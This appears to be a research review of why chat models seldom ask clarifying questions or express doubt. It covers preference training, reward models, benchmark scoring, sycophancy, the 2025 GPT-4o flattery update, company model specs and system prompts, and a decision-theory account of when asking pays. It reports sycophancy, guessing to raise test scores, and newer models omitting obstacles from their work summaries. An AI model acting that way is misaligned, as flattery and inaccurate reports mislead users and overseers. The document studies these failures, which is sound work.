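| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

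In Li and colleagues' study, the two newest models lost 15% to 30% less than GPT-4o. GPT-5.6 Luna's loss is about half the 27-point average from 2025, but much of that apparent progress comes from differences in how the two teams ran the test. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment and only 19 in Li and colleagues' study.

Results for other models are less consistent, and stronger models do not always lose fewer points. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 lost more than 40 points on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, while the older GPT-4o-mini lost 33. In Handa and Azad's search test, splitting the question lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, the highest-scoring model, by 5.4 points and that of Google's Gemma 4 31B by only 0.7.

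Maths shows the clearest improvement. GPT-4.1 lost 21 points on split maths problems in 2025, whereas GPT-5.5 lost three in Tack and colleagues' test, where users added details. The newer test was easier in one respect, because the user added details only twice after the first message, while the snowball problem arrives in five pieces. GPT-5.5 lost 19 points on search, so the improvement does not extend to every task.

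Studies that don't split instructions also find that models do worse later in a conversation, but they can't show that a wrong guess is the cause. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, but the follow-up questions may have been harder.

None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, which Huang and Zhang tested for sycophancy. It is therefore unknown how much a wrong early guess still harms those models' later answers.

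## Does training discourage questions, doubt and disagreement?

Preference training makes chat models hedge less and can make them more likely to agree with a user's mistake. It explains less of the shortage of clarifying questions, because models rarely asked them even before this training. Most tests also encourage guessing, because they give no credit for answering "I don't know".

### Ratings that stop after one reply

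In preference training, a rater usually compares two replies to the same message, and the conversation ends there. For example, a user might ask how to get rid of a mole. One reply explains how doctors remove moles from the skin, and the other asks whether the mole is on the user's skin or in the garden. The benefit of asking would appear in the next reply, which the rater never sees. A rater who didn't write the message also can't tell whether the first reply answers what the user meant, and so has to compare a page of information with a reply that contains none.

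Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found signs that training discourages questions in UltraFeedback, a collection of paired replies for preference training. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. This evidence is indirect because a language model chose which replies were preferred, and the count includes every kind of question, even offers such as "Would you like to know more?"

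The same paper contains the most direct test of what training does. The researchers took 100 conversations in which one person gave another emotional support, and had a model write each of the supporter's messages based on the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled the messages that asked for clarification, asked a follow-up question or simply acknowledged what the other person had said. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small downloadable model, first by instruction tuning and then by preference training, and repeated the test at ten points in each stage.

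Besides counting these moves, they measured whether the model made them at the same points as the human supporter, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is a perfect match.

| Move | Share of human messages | Share of model messages: before preference training | After | Match with the human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 12 | 10 |
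| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 18 | 15 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 27 | 19 |

Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on the match, while preference training steadily worsened it for all three moves. Some of the initial drop may be due to chance, because the researchers began preference training from the version with the best match so far, but chance would not explain the continued decline.

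The model asked for clarification at a rate of 0.5% before preference training and 0.9% after it. This difference is well within chance, so the results do not show that preference training made the model ask less. The rate was already far below the human rate before preference training. A more likely cause of the low rate is the set of examples used for instruction tuning. Only 12% of them contained any question from the assistant, so a model that imitates them learns mostly to answer.

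Shaikh and colleagues also examined Llama models that other researchers had trained on human preferences. In those models, the three moves became 7% or 12% less frequent on average, depending on the training method, and the match with people fell by about 40%. All these models are small and date from 2023 or early 2024, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown.

Preference training can also encourage questions and expressions of doubt. In *It Depends* (2025), researchers trained a model on preferences that included clarifying questions, some of them in reply to clearly ambiguous requests. The model's replies then shifted towards clarification and hedging in all five languages tested. The shift was large enough that the researchers recommend adding unambiguous questions to the training data to encourage direct answers where appropriate.

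Raters may have good reasons to prefer a direct answer, since many requests are clear and an unnecessary question uses up a turn. Instructing a model to ask does not solve this. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions where necessary, its rate of asking them rose from zero to 1.2%, but the timing of its questions matched that of the human supporters no better than chance. Ratings of single replies therefore undervalue good questions and provide little information about which questions are good.

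### Ratings of hedged replies

Developers usually train a reward model so that the gap between two replies' scores predicts the odds that a rater would choose the higher-scoring one. A gap of *d* means odds of *e*^*d* to 1, where *e* is about 2.72, so equal scores mean even odds.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues used a public reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities, varying how the replies opened. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" −1.86. Taken at face value, the gap of 5.89 between plain statements and hedges corresponds to predicted odds of about 360 to 1 that a rater would choose the plain statement.

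The raters' choices were much less one-sided. In the reward model's training data, hedges appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of preferred ones, and raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters seem to have preferred plain wording to confident wording. The reward model had apparently turned a mild preference into a nearly invariable one, although results from one reward model and one kind of question can't show how common this is.

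Raters who reject hedged replies may even be sensible to do so, if those replies tend to be worse. Zhou and colleagues separately put multiple-choice questions to nine models, and hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. Raters may therefore have been rejecting errors, but a problem arises when the reward model learns to penalise the hedge itself. A wrong answer is more useful with a hedge than without one, because the reader has a reason to check it.

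Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, separated these two possibilities by adding different confidence scores to two copies of the same reply. One copy had a score between 7 and 10, and the other had a score between 0 and 3. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the reply was labelled the worse of a pair in the original data set.

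Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. The models gave a wide range of confidence scores before training but mostly high ones afterwards. Ordinary preference training generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration. The researchers then showed that preference training can work without rewarding overconfidence. They retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred replies and low confidence on rejected ones. Compared with ordinary preference training, this lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error on school maths problems by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

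Zhou and colleagues found that models in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families hedged more often than they expressed certainty if they had no preference training, while models with it expressed certainty more often. Preference training therefore explains the lack of hedging better than it explains the lack of clarifying questions.

Reward models can also favour vague replies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives an example in which most human judges chose a reply with specific technical details, but the reward model scored a list of broad points higher. A vague reply is less likely to be wrong, but it doesn't show what the chat model is unsure about.

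### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models with students who should never leave an exam question blank because there is no penalty for wrong answers.

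A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right. Answering gains *p* points on average and loses (1 − *p*)*L*, so it beats saying "I don't know" when *p* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

A tester who wants answers only when the model's confidence exceeds some threshold *t* can set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). Then 1 + *L* equals 1/(1 − *t*), and *L*/(1 + *L*) comes to exactly *t*. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 points and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, which is a slip.)

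The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each model would have a 90% chance of being right on 60 of the same 100 questions and a 20% chance on the other 40. One model answers all 100, and the other answers only the 60 for which its confidence is fairly high.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
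| Answers everything | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62 | 24 | −52 |
| Admits ignorance | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | 48 | 36 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, the grading guide might still favour a fair answer with some invented facts over "I don't know". The researchers trace the wrong guesses themselves to the first stage of training, not to scoring. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from that stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that scoring then discourages developers from teaching the model to admit ignorance, because developers choose data, methods and models partly by their test results.

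*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, measures what models would lose through such honesty. The researchers put the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to four models. They then added a safeguard that has the model answer each question twice and decline to answer if the two replies conflict. The table gives percentages of all questions, and the figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

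| Model | Right | Right with safeguard | Wrong | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

With the safeguard, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and seven fewer right answers per 100 questions. Its score would therefore fall on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

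Claude Opus 4.5 seems to be an exception to the paper's claim that language models are always in "exam mode". In the paper's own figures, it left about a third of the questions unanswered even without the safeguard. It gave the fewest right answers, but would rank second if each error lost a point. There is an incentive to guess, but a developer can evidently resist it and accept a lower score.

Telling the models about the penalty helped only partly. They declined more questions as the penalty rose, but with 3 or 9 points deducted for each error, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. Better scoring rules can reward a model for declining questions it is likely to get wrong, but the model still has to learn to identify them.

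The same arithmetic applies during training, where many reasoning models learn by attempting problems and receiving a reward for each right answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such rewards often worsen calibration and lead to more wrong answers in other subjects, because they do not penalise guessing. This can happen even if no rater marks an answer down for expressing uncertainty.

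Damani and colleagues had the model output a confidence score after reasoning, and added a penalty equal to the square of the gap between that score and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 points at 90% confidence, but only 0.25 at 50%. With this penalty, both accuracy and calibration improved.

Scoring rules better explain why models don't express doubt than why they don't ask clarifying questions. Kalai and colleagues leave ambiguous requests out of their analysis. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones does not count as an error in their theory. However, they note in the *Nature* version that a test that accepts only right answers also gives no credit for asking for clarification.

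### Ratings that favour agreement

Raters are somewhat more likely to prefer replies that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and calculated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Being truthful also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

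Sharma and colleagues also tested replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the mistake higher than the agreeing reply, but the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects higher scores for fuller replies. The agreeing replies were also unusually convincing, because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts.

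A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), finds that the preference for agreement is weaker and often reasonable. The study used a language model to grade how strongly replies in three data sets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The gaps below show how often raters chose the more agreeable reply minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

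| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three data sets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The last row shows how much the results depend on who rates the replies. In HH-RLHF, paid workers played the user. Community Alignment drew on people in five countries and aimed to capture a range of values. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on replies in their own conversations, and they favoured agreement most when they were wrong about morals or relationships. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) similarly suggest in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, because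 that person may share the mistake.

Even a slight preference among raters for agreement can have a large effect if training optimises for it strongly enough. Suppose that before this training, 30% of a model's replies to a mistaken message agree with the mistake, and that raters choose an agreeing reply over a correction 55% of the time. Suppose too that all agreeing replies earn one reward and all corrections another. In Shapira and colleagues' model, training multiplies the initial 30:70 odds of agreement by (55/45)^β, where β measures how strongly the developer optimises for reward.

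Agreement rises from 30% to only 34% with β at 1, to 54% with β at 5, and to 76% with β at 10. If raters instead choose the correction 55% of the time, agreement falls to 5% with β at 10. A model that already corrects the mistake almost every time changes little, because training has few agreeing replies to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models gave agreeing replies a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's error. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and selected the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of replies grew, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had the higher average score, and less often on the rest.

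This helps explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues obtained with Claude 2's reward model. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but some kinds increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present when that training began, so earlier stages must have contributed, and the training did not remove it.

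Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions that emphasised values they had chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. A small Llama model trained on the resulting grades agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played down the same values. When the researchers chose values at random, inappropriate agreement rose in some cases and fell in others.

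### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation. The company had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people give them soon after reading a reply. Someone just told that a rash business plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up, and the rating will stand even if the plan later fails. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy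 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers had been told to focus on tone and style and had no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead after users responded well in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to different versions. Because the test measured immediate approval, it was unlikely to reveal that a model had learned to seek it.

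This was not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, and most of what is known about the cause comes from its own account. The episode is still useful evidence because it involved a widely used product and ratings from its users. It also fits the Chatbot Arena result, in which people voting on their own conversations often rewarded unwarranted agreement.

### What companies changed

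OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o and said it would revise how it collects feedback, giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when bad advice has consequences that the user notices. It may not help when flattery makes people more eager to return, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

The company also promised more personalisation, to give users greater control over how ChatGPT behaves. Some personalisation can increase sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a user profile directly before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Letting users choose a model's manner is different from giving the model facts about them, but a product can do both.

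In 2026, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented scenarios that targeted a known weakness, sycophancy about relationships, rather than relying on general ratings to correct it.

It is harder for one company to change how tests are scored. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of Kalai and colleagues' paper for general readers, stresses that models don't inevitably invent answers, because they can decline to answer when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues want each question in the main benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer. They argue that a few separate tests of honesty would do little while most tests still reward guessing. Until the main benchmarks change, a developer that adopts a safeguard like the one in the *Nature* experiment must accept a visible loss of accuracy, which was between 3 and 13 points for the four models in that experiment.

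## What do AI companies tell their models to do with unclear requests?

OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to ask for clarification on some unclear requests but to try answering most of them first, so a model that rarely asks may be doing what its developer wants.

OpenAI and Anthropic instruct their models in two ways. Each publishes a long description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec at OpenAI and a constitution at Anthropic, and trains the models to follow it. Both companies also write system prompts, and Anthropic publishes the ones it uses in its Claude apps.

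### OpenAI's Model Spec

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" and "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By February 2025, the rule on clarifying questions had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). OpenAI classed both rules as guidelines, the rank that is easiest to override.

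The October 2025 version of the Model Spec ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Only OpenAI can change the rules at the top, most of which prohibit serious harm. Below these come instructions from developers, who build their own products on OpenAI's models, and then instructions from users. Some of the Spec's rules have user-level rank, so a user or developer can override them, but only explicitly. The model can set aside a guideline without being told to, based on the context or information about the user.

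Suppose a company builds a recipe app on an OpenAI model and tells the model to answer every message with a complete recipe in a fixed layout. A user with a nut allergy asks for a dinner recipe without mentioning the allergy. The company's instruction doesn't mention questions, but asking one would violate it, so the instruction overrides the guideline on asking. The rule against lying had user-level rank in February 2025, so the same instruction would not permit the model to lie about the ingredients.

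Ranking questions low makes practical sense because some software uses a model's output directly and needs it in an exact format, so an unexpected question could break the program. The Spec's defaults also settle some questions in advance, such as whether to explain code or just supply it when a user asks for some. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference.

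In the October 2025 version, OpenAI recommended asking questions and expressing uncertainty to address different kinds of error. A model may misunderstand the task, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI said the model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate. A model may also understand the task but do it badly, for example by giving the wrong dose of a medicine. For these errors, OpenAI recommended expressing uncertainty, among other precautions.

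OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new version groups both kinds of error together as failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate. The distinction is useful because expressing uncertainty doesn't help a user who has lost their files.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to its guidance on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises in users' requests. The update also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

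The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives more attention to what users mean. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't address the situation. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request. If the request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities where it can, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative.

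Covering every possibility works for the question about getting rid of a mole, because a reply can address moles on skin and moles in lawns in two short paragraphs. It works less well for the dinner recipe, since the user might have any of a dozen allergies. It also makes replies longer, and the replies in Shaikh and colleagues' logs already often went beyond the request.

OpenAI says the model should also check with users who might later regret their request, such as someone sending an angry email. The model can point out the possible regret, but it should not act on its prediction of what the user will decide as if the user had already decided it. OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval, and also against one that "privately decides" what someone really wants. Stating an assumption avoids deciding privately, because the user can see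 the guess and reject it.

Models can also fill gaps in a request with what they know about the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using past conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people want. Mowshowitz adds that the model should not overgeneralise from this evidence or let it override the details of a request, and that it should use the evidence silently or naturally where possible. Silent use may feel smoother, but it can hide an assumption. A user who once asked for a vegan recipe for a friend might not realise why every later recipe leaves out meat.

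OpenAI limits what its models may infer. Users can ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but according to Newsroom America, the model should not adopt one just because they seem to want to hear it, which would be a form of sycophancy.

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. This matters especially for clarifying questions, because "when appropriate" and "as needed" leave the model to decide when to ask. Almost everyone would want a model to ask before deleting a desktop full of files, but it is less obvious whether it should ask before choosing the tone of a letter to a landlord.

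### Claude's system prompts

Anthropic has published a more specific rule in its *System Prompts*. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, Anthropic writes that when a request leaves out minor details, people usually want a reasonable attempt now and do not want "to be interviewed first". It tells Claude to ask first only when it cannot answer without the missing information, for instance when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there.

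Claude should try tools that might supply the missing information, such as a search, a location lookup or a calendar, before asking the user. It should also continue a task to a complete answer instead of stopping partway, which discourages mid-task questions too.

A calendar can show which Tuesday a user means, but a web search is less likely to show what the user meant. If Claude treats a successful search as proof that it has understood the question, the April rule could make it ask too few clarifying questions. In Su and Cardie's study, Wikipedia passages similarly made most models ask less.

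The test in the April passage is whether Claude can answer at all, but a wrong guess may do serious harm even when Claude can answer. For example, Claude could easily write a dinner recipe without knowing about a nut allergy. The passage covers only "minor details", and an allergy is not minor, but Claude has to recognise that someone might have one before it can treat the missing information as important.

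Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Opus 5 system prompt dated 9 November 2026, no longer has this passage in its section on tone and formatting, where the April prompt had it. The section keeps a shorter rule from the April prompt, under which Claude should try to address even an ambiguous request before asking for clarification and should ask no more than one question per reply. Opus 5 was no longer Anthropic's newest model by then, since the prompt lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the publicly available models.

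Anthropic may have shortened the wording because Claude no longer needs the removed instruction, rather than because it wants Claude to ask more. OpenAI, for example, once told its models to show their working on difficult calculations, and says that newer ones learn to do so in training.

The November prompt does have Claude ask first about medicine for children. The reason it gives is that a small error can seriously harm a baby or toddler. The procedure is as follows:

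1. If the user has given neither the child's age nor the child's weight, Claude asks for both.
2. If web search is available, Claude finds the product's label and checks it against an official copy.
3. Claude reports the dose on the label for that age and weight, and any instruction to consult a doctor.
4. If Claude can't find the label, it gives no figure from memory. It refers the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

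If a doctor has prescribed the medicine, Claude defers to the prescription label instead. Asking the user provides details that only they know, and using the label avoids relying on information the model might misremember. The procedure applies only when the user explicitly says that the medicine is for a child and isn't a health professional asking for work purposes. A parent who types "How much ibuprofen for a fever?" would not trigger the question, because they haven't mentioned a child. The wording also doesn't make clear whether Claude should ask for the child's weight when the parent gives only an age.

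Both prompts also restrict guesses and questions. When content is aimed at minors, they forbid Claude to add unstated assumptions that would make a request seem safer than it was as written. If Claude suspects that someone is in a mental health crisis, they tell it to express its concern directly instead of asking safety assessment questions.

The November prompt also tells Claude to generally avoid quoting or paraphrasing the user's message, because this can seem rude. Clark and Schaefer count paraphrase among the strongest ways to show understanding, so the rule removes a chance for users to notice a misreading. The loss may be small when a model would only have repeated the user's words, since such repetition did not help people spot wrong moves in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment. Claude can still write "I take it you mean the animal", because this adds an interpretation to the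 user's words.

Both prompts instruct Claude to keep caveats brief and, for legal and financial questions, to mention that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser. This reminder depends on the topic, not on how likely the answer is to be wrong, so it works more like a fixed disclaimer than a hedge.

Anthropic's system prompts for its website and mobile apps can't explain most of the low rates of clarifying questions in published research. They don't apply to the API, which developers and most researchers use to send requests to a model. A developer who builds a product on Claude writes a separate system prompt, which can make Claude ask more or less often.

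### Agents that run into obstacles

In the March 2026 post, OpenAI says it expects models acting as agents to fill in many details without asking, while carefully controlling the effects of their actions. They should avoid irreversible actions, keep what they do in proportion to the goal and reduce unpleasant surprises. These rules limit the harm from bad guesses, because a user can correct a wrong assumption more easily if the agent can undo what it has done.

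The October 2026 Spec lowered the rule on side effects to user-level rank, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. Previously, nobody outside OpenAI could override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

An agent may also find that it can't finish the job, for example because a file is missing. It should report this plainly, even if it has no question to ask. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec required a model that cannot fulfil an instruction to say so, then carry on with the rest if it can.

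OpenAI's newest models sometimes fail to do this. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company reported that these two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who reads a summary that leaves out such an obstacle would have no reason to look for it.

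It may be easier to teach an agent through instructions to report a missing file than to ask a good question, because the agent has already run into the missing file. To ask a good question, it must work out which of many missing details matters.

### Whether models follow the instructions

Neither company claims that its models always behave as it intends. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. OpenAI admitted something similar about the Model Spec in October 2026. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article for teams that use these products, concludes that such teams can find out how well the models comply only by using them.

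In March 2026, OpenAI gave several reasons for the gap between the Spec and its models' behaviour. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of current models, so training may not have caught up. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in an unfamiliar case. For example, it might learn to ask about a missing attachment but not about allergies the user hasn't mentioned.

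*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow its Model Spec. OpenAI tried to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples of each. It reports broad improvement over time, but notes that a small part of this comes from judging older models by newer rules. A few examples per statement can reveal obvious failures, but they are not enough to measure how often a model asks at the right moment across the wide variety of requests people send.

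It is hard to judge whether a model follows a vague rule, even with plenty of data. If OpenAI tells a model to ask clarifying questions "when appropriate" and it asks them in 2% of its replies, that rate doesn't show whether it is following the rule. The rule in Anthropic's April prompt is easier to test, because researchers could send Claude requests that it can't answer without a missing detail and compare how often it asks for the detail with and without the rule in its prompt.

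Models covered by the same Spec can also differ. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that on 29 October 2026, the day the new Spec appeared, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for ChatGPT users on the free and Go plans. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the same main GPT-6 model and got the change only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limit.

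## When is a clarifying question worth asking?

A clarifying question is worth asking when the answer is likely to improve the reply enough to justify the user's effort in giving it. OpenAI's phrase "when appropriate" leaves that judgment to the model, but decision theory provides a way to calculate it, which favours asking when mistakes would be serious and hard to notice. When the user can easily see and correct a wrong guess, stating the guess and carrying on is often about as good as asking.

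### Acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped put meetings in the calendar. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

Horvitz writes this probability as *p*(*G*|*E*), the probability that the user has goal *G* given evidence *E*. Here the evidence is the text of the message. Each option has two utilities, one if the user has the goal and one if they don't. A utility is a score from 0 to 1 for how good the result is for the user. The scores in the table are invented.

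| Option | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fill in an appointment | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of its two scores, weighted by their probabilities. With these scores, doing nothing is best when the probability is below 33%, acting is best above 78%, and asking is best in between. A program therefore needs only two thresholds, and LookOut let users set them. The right thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted appointment does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts.

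A chat model can rarely do nothing, since the user has just asked it for something. It also has to consider many possible goals instead of one, so the formula must be more general.

### What an answer is worth

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of asking a question as follows:

*V*(*a* | *h*) = E{ max E[*U*(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*] } − max E[*U*(*y*) | *h*]

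- *h* is the conversation so far.
- *a* is the question the assistant is considering.
- *o* is the user's answer, which the assistant can't know in advance.
- *y* is a result the assistant could produce, and *U*(*y*) is how much that result is worth to this user.
- E is an expected value, meaning an average weighted by probability, and the vertical bar means "given".
- max means that the assistant picks the *y* with the highest expected value.

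The last term is the best result the assistant can expect if it acts now. The first term is the best it can expect after hearing the user's answer, and the curly brackets show an average over all the answers the user might give. The difference between the two terms is the expected benefit of asking. This doesn't include the user's effort, so Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, subtract a penalty for each question and have the assistant ask only if the remaining benefit is positive.

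A clarifying question isn't worth asking if the answer wouldn't change the result, even if the assistant would learn a lot from it. M R and colleagues imagine a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably more useful.

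Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, describe a sweet factory that wants the most profitable blend of ingredients but has two wrong prices in its records. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same. Asking about that price would improve the factory's profit forecast but not change its plan. Correcting the price of maltose does change the best blend, so that is the price to ask about. Across 43 planning tasks, four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that would not.

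The value of a question also depends on what the assistant already knows. In one of the tasks, planning rides for two vehicles, a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference by itself but did once the other missing facts were known. An assistant that considers questions one at a time can therefore undervalue a question that matters only in combination with another.

### Asking, guessing and stating an assumption

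Suppose that on a Wednesday a user asks a model to write an invitation to dinner "next Friday". The model assigns a 70% probability to the Friday of the following week and 30% to the Friday two days away. If the wrong date reaches the guests, correcting it takes the user eight minutes, whereas answering a clarifying question takes one minute.

If the model silently picks the more likely date and the user never checks it, the expected loss is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4 minutes. A question that settles the matter takes one minute, so asking saves an average of 1.4 minutes. More generally, asking is better when the chance of error exceeds 1/8, because a wrong guess loses eight minutes and a question takes one.

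The model can also write the invitation and add, "I've taken next Friday to mean the one after this." A user who notices a wrong assumption can correct it in two minutes before sending the invitation. If they notice with probability *q*, the expected loss is 0.3 × [2*q* + 8(1 − *q*)] minutes.

| What the model does | Expected loss in minutes |
|---|---|
| Guesses silently | 2.40 |
| Asks | 1.00 |
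| States its assumption, and the user notices a wrong one 80% of the time | 0.96 |
| States its assumption, and the user notices a wrong one 40% of the time | 1.68 |

Stating the assumption beats asking only if the user would notice a mistake at least 78% of the time. At 80%, the advantage is only about two seconds, roughly the time it takes to read the extra sentence. Stating the assumption does better when the model's guess is more likely to be right. With a 10% chance of error, it beats asking even if users notice only 40% of wrong assumptions.

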